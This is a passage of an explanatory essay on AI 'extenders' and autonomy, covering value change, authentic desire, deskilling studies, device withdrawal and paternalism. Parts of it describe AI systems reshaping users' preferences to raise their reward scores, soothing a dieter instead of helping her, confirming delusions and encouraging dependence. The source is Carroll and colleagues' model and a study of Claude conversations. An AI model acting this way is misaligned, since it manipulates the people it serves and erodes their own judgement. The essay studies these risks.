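It also matters who benefits from the restraint and whether it ends. The crew gained nothing by keeping Ulysses tied up, and they released him once the ship had passed the island. A company that sells a subscription users can't cancel, supposedly to strengthen their resolve, profits from holding them to it and sets no point at which they are released.

### Choices that change the chooser

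The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a more basic difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul imagines that you could become a vampire, and that friends who have done it tell you they love their new lives. A standard way to choose rationally is to weigh how good each outcome would be for you and how likely it is. You can't do this here, because you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one. The change would also alter what you care about, so it isn't clear whether your present preferences should count or the vampire's. Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally by asking whether you want to discover who you would become.

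Adopting an extender for life could be a choice of this kind. Enthusiastic reviews from people who have used one for five years would resemble the vampires' testimony, because the device may have changed what makes them content, even if they are as content as they say.

One reply to Paul is that nobody needs to imagine a new life from the inside if there is good evidence about how similar people have fared. This reply works best for outcomes that don't depend on users saying they are pleased, such as sleep quality, debt and how often they see friends. A buyer could learn something from those figures that the reviews leave out.

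Paul's argument is about rational choice, and consent can be valid without meeting that standard. An adult who has been deaf from birth can validly consent to a cochlear implant without knowing what hearing will be like. The argument does cast doubt on whether one signature can cover everything an extender later does to its user. Users can more easily consent responsibly to a trial, while the old ways of doing things are still available, than to a lifelong change. An extender also works more slowly than a vampire's bite, so its user has many chances to stop. But the user will have changed slightly by each of those chances, and may by then have desires that the device led them to form.

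## Changes to what a person wants and values

Suppose Reko used to love his choir, but after three years with his assistant he has left it and doesn't miss it. Perhaps he discovered he would rather spend his evenings with his children. Or perhaps the assistant left rehearsals out of his plans and praised him for working late, until he stopped caring about singing. Either way, he tells his friends he is happier now. He may well be right, but in the second case the assistant helped to produce both the change and his approval of it.

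Asking the earlier Reko wouldn't settle the matter, because he might have objected to any life without a choir, even one he would later have good reasons to prefer. Paul's vampire example raises the same puzzle, and *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes it for people deciding whether to become parents. Extenders add another difficulty, because their makers may profit from the values users end up with.

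### When a desire is one's own

In a 1971 article on people's attitudes to their own desires, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who crave the same drug. One wishes he were rid of the craving, while the other is glad to have it. On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict identifies with his desire and the unwilling one is moved by something he rejects. The distinction fits someone who can't stop checking an app and wishes he didn't want to.

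An extender could make a desire it produced pass the test by also changing how the person feels about that desire. If Reko's assistant made him want to work late and also made him proud of wanting it, he would identify with the desire completely. Frankfurt accepted this result because he thought it didn't matter how a person had come to identify with a desire. His view is hard to accept when a company has produced both the desire and the pride.

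John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire's history does matter. On his account, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. They must be minimally rational when they consider this, and nothing may interfere with their ability to reflect. If Reko would be angry to learn how the assistant had used praise, his new love of work fails this test.

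But the assistant might have spent three years persuading him that sensible people let software improve their tastes. He would then be untroubled by the explanation, and since he reasons well about everything else, it would be hard to show that his reflection was impaired. The test can also reject values that seem to be a person's own. A 40-year-old violinist may still resent her father for bullying her into practising, yet her love of music seems as much her own as anything about her.

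Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case that challenges any test of autonomy based only on what a person is like now. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who developed her values over many years. Beth is just as gifted but cares more about other things, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth reflects on these values, approves of them and sees no reason to change. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in holding them and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't shed.

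Mele's diagnosis may not cover a slow change. Suppose the assistant gives Reko one true and relevant reason each day to care more about work, and never mentions a reason to care about singing. He considers each reason properly and could change his mind on any day. No single step bypasses his judgement, but after a thousand days he may have changed as much as Beth did overnight. Mele's diagnosis covers this case only if selecting which reasons to give him counts as bypassing his judgement.

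Zohny and colleagues use feelings of alienation to identify one kind of harm, but their examples show why these feelings can't also determine whether a desire is a person's own. A patient with Parkinson's disease may keep consenting to brain stimulation that makes some mental states feel alien, because it lets the patient pursue things that matter more. The treatment then damages mental integrity, in their sense, while increasing autonomy overall. People can also lose autonomy without feeling alienated, as when someone misinforms them about what they are agreeing to, and Beth doesn't feel alienated either.

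Christman's question is probably the most useful one for designers of extenders, because they can ask it before changing anybody. They can describe a proposed method of influence to people who have never used the device and ask whether they would object. The answers can't settle whether a particular user's desire is his own, but the device hasn't shaped those answers.

### A model with changing values

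Designers have to answer the question, because software that learns from rewards needs something to maximise. In the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and tries to collect the largest total. A fixed reward function gives the value of each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that this function is fixed.

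They add the user's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's action a in world state s affects both the next world state and the next θ. The same action can therefore be good by the user's current values and bad by their later ones, so the designer has to decide which θ's reward function to use to score each step.

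In a hypothetical example lasting ten steps, a student named Tomas wants to study alone. If his extender doesn't interfere, each step is worth 5 by his values. The extender could instead use the first step to make him want to scroll through videos, and keep him scrolling for all ten. Each step of scrolling is worth 10 by his new values and 0 by his old ones.

| Values used to score the steps | Total if left alone | Total if changed |
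|---|---|---|
| Those he holds at the end | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Those he holds at each moment | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 |
| Those he holds at the start | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

If the extender is scored by Tomas's final values, it does twice as well by changing him, and he would sincerely agree that it had. If it is scored by the values he holds at each moment, it loses points only on the first step, when he still cares about studying. Changing him would still score higher over any period longer than two steps. Over three steps, for example, scrolling gives 20 and studying gives 15.

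These rules resemble methods that companies already use. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a recommender system on clicks over time is close to the moment-by-moment rule. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is closer to the final-values rule, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

Planning over a shorter period could protect Tomas under the moment-by-moment rule, but it isn't a general solution. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets attention immediately but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead would choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would avoid it. Under the final-values rule, even a single step is enough to make changing Tomas worthwhile for the system, because he scores that step with the values the system gave him.

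The initial-values rule forbids the change, since 0 is less than 50. Now suppose that Tomas starts out wanting only to scroll, which is worth 5 a step to him, and the extender could interest him in astronomy. Astronomy would be worth 10 a step by his new values, but it is worth 0 by his present ones. The sums are the same, so the rule forbids this change too. A teacher who followed it could never interest a pupil in a subject the pupil thought worthless. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that the same mathematical model can fit one story in which the influence seems sinister and another in which it seems welcome, so we can't identify the right rule from the mathematics alone.

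The initial-values rule doesn't even reliably prevent change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Similarly, if a user at first believed in conspiracy theories and wanted to see more of them, an assistant following this rule would draw him back whenever he began to lose interest.

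Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One scores each step by the values the person would have had at that point without the system, so it gives up on helping anyone develop better values than those. Their most cautious rule lets the system act only if, by every set of values the person could come to hold, the result is at least as good as doing nothing. This would protect Tomas's studies, but it would also block the astronomy, and in some of their examples it prevents the system from acting at all. They conclude that each rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

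The totals that favour changing Tomas are also suspect because they treat 10 points from the new Tomas as worth twice as much as 5 from the old one, although the new Tomas may simply be easier to please. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their model can represent his wishes about the change itself only indirectly. He might see no value in astronomy now but wish he were the sort of person who did, and Frankfurt would give that wish a lot of weight.

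### Changes a person can steer

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how it comes about, and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them many videos about it.

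All three end up with the same new value, so the value can't explain why Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't. As a starting point, Ammann proposes that the difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case is less clear. Nobody coerced them, but they didn't set out to explore jazz, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive watching.

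It can distinguish cases that the sums for Tomas can't. If he tries a few evenings of astronomy out of curiosity and knows he can drop it, the change is legitimate even though it scored 0 by his earlier values. If the extender makes scrolling hard to stop, the change is illegitimate however much he enjoys it.

The account is strict about changes that nobody can stop halfway. Someone who becomes a parent can't try it for a month and then decide against it, yet the change in their values may be entirely welcome. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy would sometimes mean missing a good change, but thinks the alternative is riskier. Being able to stop a change also protects people only if they want to stop it. Reko could have told his assistant at any time to put the choir back in his calendar, but as he lost interest in singing, he lost his reason to do so. A reminder he wrote at the beginning,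 saying what he would hate to lose, might have helped him more than the option to stop.

The dieter described by Clowes and colleagues has the opposite problem. He is trying to change, and his extender makes this harder by continuing to offer him the takeaways he used to order. It predicts what he will want from what he wanted before, and acting on the prediction helps make it true, even though nobody has planted a new desire in him. Clowes and colleagues think the extender may adjust in time, but each time he gives in and orders a pizza, it gets more evidence of the old pattern. They cite Delacroix and Veale's worry that such technology can gradually coax people into fitting the profile that the software, or the company behind it, has of them.

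Clowes and colleagues contrast this with self-tracking, in which people record their sleep, exercise or meals, set goals and watch their progress. A self-tracking device also collects a detailed history, but the user consults it to change. They connect self-tracking with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that human agency depends on planning, reflection and self-regulation, all of which a device might support. The extender could help the dieter by using his order history to show how many weeks he had gone without a takeaway.

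An extender should not always follow the user's declared goal, as Reko's ban on choir invitations showed, but it can also do harm by abandoning that goal. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants to eat healthily and asks for help from an assistant whose training rewards her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. If the assistant had only kept offering her burgers, she would still have been worried about her health and so had a reason to try again.

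### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

An extender might avoid replacing its user's values by helping the user apply the ones they already have. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) discusses several proposals for moral advisers of this kind. In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, the adviser takes the user's stated values, works out what they imply in the situation and recommends what to do. Lara and Deckers propose an adviser that questions users, as Socrates did, so that they think more carefully and reach their own conclusions.

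Erler and Müller think delegation is sometimes reasonable. Their character Theodore wants a decent pension and doesn't want to learn about investing, so he can reasonably leave most investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial. But they think someone who always deferred to a device on serious moral questions, and could only repeat its explanation when asked for reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

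One reply is that if the adviser has become part of Theodore's mind, its moral reasoning is his own. Erler and Müller point out that this reply depends on the disputed claim that outside devices can be parts of a mind. It also seems to wrongly count complete deference as independent thought. Their better reply is that people needn't obey an adviser that gives verdicts. They can read its justification, disagree and overrule it, as they might with a wise friend.

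An adviser that works from stated values has the same weakness as the initial-values rule. Suppose Reko told his assistant when he installed it that his career came first, and now asks whether to move his elderly mother into a care home. The assistant could give an answer consistent with a priority he no longer holds. Asking him something like what he would miss about having her nearby might help him notice that he had changed.

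But questions can steer as well. If the assistant asks six times about the harm to his career and never about his mother's wishes, Reko will reach his own conclusion, but from a lopsided view of the decision. He may also hold it more firmly than he would a verdict from the assistant, because he thinks he worked it out alone. To check for this, the maker could give the assistant's questions to people who start with opposite opinions and see whether they all shift in the same direction. Some shift would be acceptable if the questions brought out facts that everybody ought to consider. Direct answers are sometimes appropriate too, since a person who asks whether it is wrong to read his daughter's diary may reasonably want an opinion.

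### Moral judgements in real conversations

Many people already ask chatbots for moral verdicts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in keeping with those values.

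The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For values, they looked for users who handed their moral judgements over to Claude. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

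| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

The frequencies come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, which also gives a rate of between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for mild cases of each type. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In cases involving values, Claude most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a user's partner toxic or narcissistic. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely challenged them.

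Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. The cases involving actions included users who sent romantic messages that Claude had written and then said things like "it wasn't me". They found no such cases for value judgements. This is only slightly reassuring, because their method relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation. A user who had fully adopted Claude's values would have nothing to regret, and one who came to regret it a year later would probably not return to the old chat to say so.

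The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, perhaps because those signs often included regret. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

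People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the study doesn't show how the same people would have rated a more restrained answer. Still, the pattern is consistent with people approving of these conversations unless they notice the harm. It also fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated sample over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

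They also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They had it score Claude's replies to 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. Although users seemed to favor such answers, choosing the replies with the highest scores neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much.

The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone's values over time. A person who asks Claude once whether a friend behaved badly may just be getting a second opinion, but someone who asks every day for two years might slowly adopt its standards without any single conversation looking severe. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many sessions. To detect changes in values, such a study would have to record what people cared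 about before they started using the assistant, since by the end they may not remember it accurately or may no longer think it worth mentioning.

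## Dependence, lost skills and removal of the device

Skills are easier than values to record in advance. To find out what an extender has done to someone's abilities, we can test the person three times: alone before they adopt it, with the device, and alone again after a period of use. Suppose the taxi driver who always follows her navigation app scored 60 out of 100 on a route-planning test before she had the app, 85 with it, and 50 without it two years later.

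| Quantity | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | With the app, minus alone before | 85 − 60 = 25 |
| Loss on removal | With the app, minus alone afterwards | 85 − 50 = 35 |
| Atrophy | Alone before, minus alone afterwards | 60 − 50 = 10 |

The loss when a tool is removed equals the gain from using it plus the atrophy of the user's own skill. An extender is defined as a tool whose removal causes a loss at least as large as the gain, so the atrophy must be zero or more.

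Subtracting one score from another can mislead when the person would have changed anyway. If Lewis scores 60 in arithmetic at ten and still scores 60 unaided at twelve, the difference shows no atrophy. But if he would have reached 75 without his device, it has held him back by 15 points. Helen's unaided memory score might fall from 60 to 50 while she wears her glasses, but her disease might have lowered it to 45 without them. The third score should therefore be compared with the scores of similar people who never used the device.

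### Certifying the day it stops

Hernández-Orallo and Vold want certification to cover how an extender works in use, but "most especially" what happens when it changes or stops working. An inspector who tested the driver with her app would see a score of 85 and approve the app. The danger comes when she is without the app (A[∅]) and her score is 50. By then she may have accepted work that she can't do at that level, such as taking patients to hospital through streets with no phone signal. A change to the app can be as risky as a breakdown, because she may keep trusting it in places where the new version is worse.

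Performance with a tool is also a poor guide to performance without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles in three phases, with help available only in the middle one. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and took a fraction of a point off the person's score. The researchers used people's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict how they would do in the last. The predictions were too high for those who had asked for help and too low for those who hadn't.

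The design comes close to the three measurements and includes a comparison group. Everybody improved from the first phase to the last. People without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, while people with cheap AI help gained 1.32, though this difference was statistically weak. Final accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who had used cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had worked without AI. So nobody lost skill, but cheap help probably slowed their progress.

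### Practice that never happened

A larger trial found a clearer harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students were in about fifty classrooms at one large school in Turkey, and the trial took four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. An ordinary chat version raised practice grades by 48%, and a tutor version, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, raised them by 127%.

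When the researchers took the AI away, students who had practised with the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor version largely avoided this loss, but the big gain students had made with it evidently didn't carry over to the unaided test.

The students behind the 17% figure were still learning the material, so their result isn't atrophy in the strict sense. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in adults who already knew some arithmetic. Participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning for three more problems. Participants who had used the AI solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

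Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers screened participants. They dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this screen by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment they screened everybody beforehand, and the gap among the 585 people who remained narrowed to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The participants who used the AI had probably missed some practice or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, come to expect instant answers, since they are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour.

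How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so another difference between them could explain the result.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly varying what might influence people's choices. They had 704 adults in the UK practise fractions with an AI assistant and then take a test without it. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each exercise, some participants saw a short AI-written note on how they had just used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The notes roughly halved the odds of asking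 for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct answer in the test by about half. A scoring system that gave ten points for solving a problem with no more than guidance, and one point after asking for the full answer, did not change either.

Average test scores were 65% without AI, 62% with AI alone and 67% with AI and the notes, so the danger was modest. But the notes didn't limit what people could ask for, and a maker could add them to an extender without refusing anyone an answer.

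AI can also leave people more able than they would have been without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The advantage lasted for students who had used AI to explain things, but not for those who had it write for them.

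This needn't contradict the fraction experiments. People learn fractions mostly by solving exercises, so they miss most of the learning if an AI solves the exercises for them. Someone who has to understand gene editing can let an AI do some of the writing and spend the time reading instead, as these students did.

All of these sessions were short, but people use extenders for years. Longer studies exist, but they lack random assignment. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and others that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, so a school that looked only at homework would have missed the decline.

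### Doctors who already had the skill

Skills can atrophy only in people who had them before the AI arrived. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and others examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen but still performed some examinations without it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

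The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Differences between the patients might explain it, because the comparison wasn't randomised and the two groups differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could have been due to chance.

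In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors in Norway found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three periods.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After | Gain | Loss on removal | Atrophy |
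|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 7.6 | 3.2 | −4.4 |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −1.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

The apparent lasting benefit for the inexperienced doctors in the last column almost vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. They found no significant atrophy or learning in either group. The AI wasn't an extender for the experienced doctors, since it gave them no benefit that they could lose.

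The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the danger to patients would come in the first unaided examinations after the AI is switched off, and it might not show up in an average over many months. The Norwegian study is also weak evidence about individuals, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

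### Creating dependence and ending it

The driver's 35-point loss combines two different harms. She has already lost 10 points by using the app, even if it never fails. The other 25 are a benefit of the app that she would lose only if somebody took it away.

Withdrawing an extender can leave a user worse off than before she had it, because people rearrange their lives around an ability. Helen threw away her paper labels because the glasses worked, so losing the glasses would not return her to where she started. A maker might argue that withdrawal harms nobody because it merely restores the user's earlier situation, but this is much less fair to Helen than to somebody who tried the app for a weekend.

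Removing a device can do serious harm even when there was little wrong with depending on it, as with Rita Leggett's seizure-warning implant. Cassinadri writes that the implant's warnings let her take medication in time and live an almost normal life, and that she became better able to plan, make decisions and regulate herself. He describes the harm of its unwanted removal as severe and irreversible. A test of her unaided abilities before and after would have missed much of this harm, because she had come to see the device as part of herself.

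The company's lack of money makes its decision easier to understand, but it could have foreseen running short before it implanted anything. Giving someone an ability she will come to depend on, with no plan for maintaining it, is wrong from the start, even though the harm comes only when she loses it.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is a more mixed case. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

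Most of these people probably lost little measurable ability, since the new model could do the same work. They missed the old model's familiar and sometimes flattering manner. Their distress is good evidence that a sudden ending hurts, but weak evidence of whether the attachment had been good for them. OpenAI could have been wrong both to encourage the attachment and to cut it off overnight, just as a doctor would gradually reduce a sedative even after finding that the patient should never have had it.

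The two harms call for different remedies. Hints, notes on use and regular unaided practice can limit the harm of dependence, but they would not have helped Leggett, who needed somebody to keep the implant working. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add that nobody should lose an extender because they can no longer afford it, though guaranteeing this would be expensive for a maker that charges by the month. An emotional appeal that keeps users from leaving a companion app makes both harms worse, because users depend on the app for longer and have more to lose when it closes.

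### Glasses, writing and the freedom to leave

Perhaps none of this is a problem as long as the tool keeps working. Short-sighted people depend on their glasses every day, and nobody thinks they should practise seeing without them. Andy Clark, who co-wrote *The Extended Mind*, defends this kind of reliance in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He recalls Plato's worry that writing would weaken people's memories, and argues that humans have always thought with brains and tools together. He thinks people fear that AI will make them stupid because they count only what the brain does alone. On his view, the driver's real score would be 85, and testing her without the app would be like testing a short-sighted person's eyesight without their glasses.

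Clark wants people to learn when to rely on an AI, not to trust everything it produces. The history of older tools also supports his view. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is hard to reconcile with a general cognitive decline from using technology, although people with healthy minds may simply be more likely to take it up.

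*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) accepts that routine loss of skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but argues that this reasoning fails where the tool is weakest and where it is absent. A person may lose the skill they need to notice the tool's faults. In aviation, Margondai and colleagues report that automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A scratched lens is easy for someone wearing glasses to notice, but a driver who no longer knows the better route may not notice when a navigation app chooses a poor one.

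Even if an extender were perfectly reliable, it would still matter who controls it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave whose master is kind. By this reasoning, a user who can't leave an extender has lost some autonomy even before the maker raises a price or changes a setting. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) warn in *AI as Part of Self* that independent judgement can become prohibitively hard to reclaim. They blame careless delegation for this, and don't think that every lost skill is bad.

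Autonomy can't require being able to manage without the aid, because that would exclude too many people. A person who needs insulin for diabetes is no less self-governing for taking it. Helen will never again recognise her visitors unaided, but she can have the freedom to switch to another company and take everything the glasses have learned about her.

Dependence on glasses or writing is easy to accept partly because any optician can replace a pair of glasses and nobody owns the alphabet. Relying on a kind of aid seems compatible with autonomy, but it is much harder to defend dependence on a single company that can end the service or exploit the user's need for it, unless binding rules restrain the company. Clark's argument answers the worry about lost skills better than the worry about dependence on one company.

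### What a test of reversibility would ask

A test of reversibility should therefore look at the exits as well as the skills. It would put five questions to the maker of an extender:

1. After a typical period of use, how well do people manage alone, compared with similar people who never had the device?
2. If they manage worse, how much of the ability comes back with practice, and how soon?
3. Can users move their data, and what the device has learned about them, to a rival product?
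4. What happens in the first hour after the device stops or changes, and in the first month?
5. Can users try going without it for a while and then return on the same terms?

A device doesn't need a good answer to every question. One for schoolchildren ought to do well on the first, because the children are supposed to end up knowing the subject. Glasses for people with dementia can't be expected to, so their maker should have to give stronger answers to the third and fourth. For example, if the glasses failed, could a simpler version on an ordinary phone still show Helen who was at the door? It doesn't count against a device that people can't undo what they learned from it. People can't unlearn how to read either, and the questions are about whether they can stop using a tool, which doesn't require them to return to who they were before.

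The first question takes the most data to answer. Even with more than 5,000 examinations, Pedersen and colleagues might have missed a modest change among the inexperienced doctors. A maker that tested 20 customers for a week and found no atrophy would have learned very little. It would learn more by asking many volunteers to go without the device at random times, and by measuring from the first day.

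The answer to the fourth question should hold even if the maker goes bankrupt. A promise of support from the company behind Leggett's implant would have been worth little once the company ran out of money. Before selling an extender that people will come to need, a maker could set aside enough money to run it for a year after the business closes, and leave a working copy of the software with a third party.

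## Children, patients and people in crisis

The freedom to stop using an extender protects only people who can judge when to stop. Lewis is ten, Helen's judgement is failing, and someone in a suicidal crisis may refuse help that they would have wanted a week earlier. In such cases, other people may have to act without the user's full consent.

### Two kinds of paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, a term associated with Joel Feinberg. It overrides a choice that a person isn't making competently, perhaps because he is confused or misinformed. Hard paternalism overrides a competent, informed choice to protect the person making it. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe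 and still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist would stop him.

A loud warning from Helen's glasses about a hot hob is soft paternalism at most. But if Reko knows that working late is ruining his sleep and asks his assistant for one more draft at midnight, it would be hard paternalism for the assistant to refuse for the sake of his health, and he could reasonably replace it.

Soft paternalism is much easier to defend than hard paternalism, so people are tempted to stretch it by calling every foolish choice a confused one. To prevent this, the evidence that someone can't decide should come from something other than the choice itself. Helen's wish to walk in the rain doesn't show that she is incompetent. Thinking it is July when it is January would be better evidence.

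### Helen's instructions and her daughter's consent

Competence varies with the decision. Helen may be able to decide who visits her long after she can no longer understand the terms of a software contract. Competence can also depend on which aids she has when she is tested, as with Dana and her Venn diagram. Vold and Hernández-Orallo recount a real case of people with Alzheimer's disease who did so badly on standard tests that their doctors expected to move them into full-time care. Home visits showed that they were coping alone in a big city with the help of labels, notes and open cupboards.

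While she is still competent, Helen can leave instructions for later. For example, she might agree to let the glasses alert her daughter if Helen goes out at night. Her consent then still applies when she can no longer give it, but by that time she may not want what she asked for.

Philosophers have debated this using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Ronald Dworkin held that if someone like Margo had earlier refused life-saving treatment should she develop dementia, doctors should respect her refusal, because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient as she is now has interests of her own and may no longer care about those earlier values.

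An extender raises the same conflict in smaller ways. Suppose Helen wrote that the glasses must always correct her mistakes. Every morning she now asks where her husband is, and the glasses tell her that he died, which is news to her each time. She presumably meant the instruction to protect her from deception, not to put her through this. The glasses could offer to show her photographs of him without claiming that he is alive. They could do this more confidently if she had also recorded her reasons for the rule.

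If Helen left no instructions, her daughter might have to decide as her guardian. A guardian can ask what Helen would have chosen, or what is best for her now. An exhausted carer may find it hard to separate these questions from what would be easiest for the family. Vold and Hernández-Orallo warn that some extenders may bypass a patient's right to decide "for the sake of having the patient under control". A guardian's consent doesn't make that acceptable. If the danger is that Helen will get lost, an alert to her daughter deals with it and leaves Helen free to go out.

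### Lewis, his parents and his teachers

Parents can consent for Lewis because he can't yet consent for himself, but he can still have a say. A ten-year-old can understand that the device watches where he looks and can tell his parents that he hates it. They can sometimes overrule him, as they might about going to the dentist, but they would need a good reason to do so every day for years.

Their consent covered help with his attention, but not everything a school might do with the data. A teacher who learns that Lewis loses concentration after 20 minutes could break up the lesson. But next year's teacher could see the same figures and decide he is a difficult child before meeting him. A weekly summary would probably be enough for planning lessons, without a minute-by-minute record of his gaze. His device also picks up speech, including that of classmates whose parents haven't consented.

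Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices that children should get to make for themselves when they grow up. By that reasoning, Lewis should be able to take over the device's settings as he grows up and delete what it recorded.

Reports to parents can also be risky. If Lewis told the device that he was afraid of someone at home, reporting this to his family could put him in danger. The report would have to go to another trusted adult.

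### What trials of therapy chatbots found

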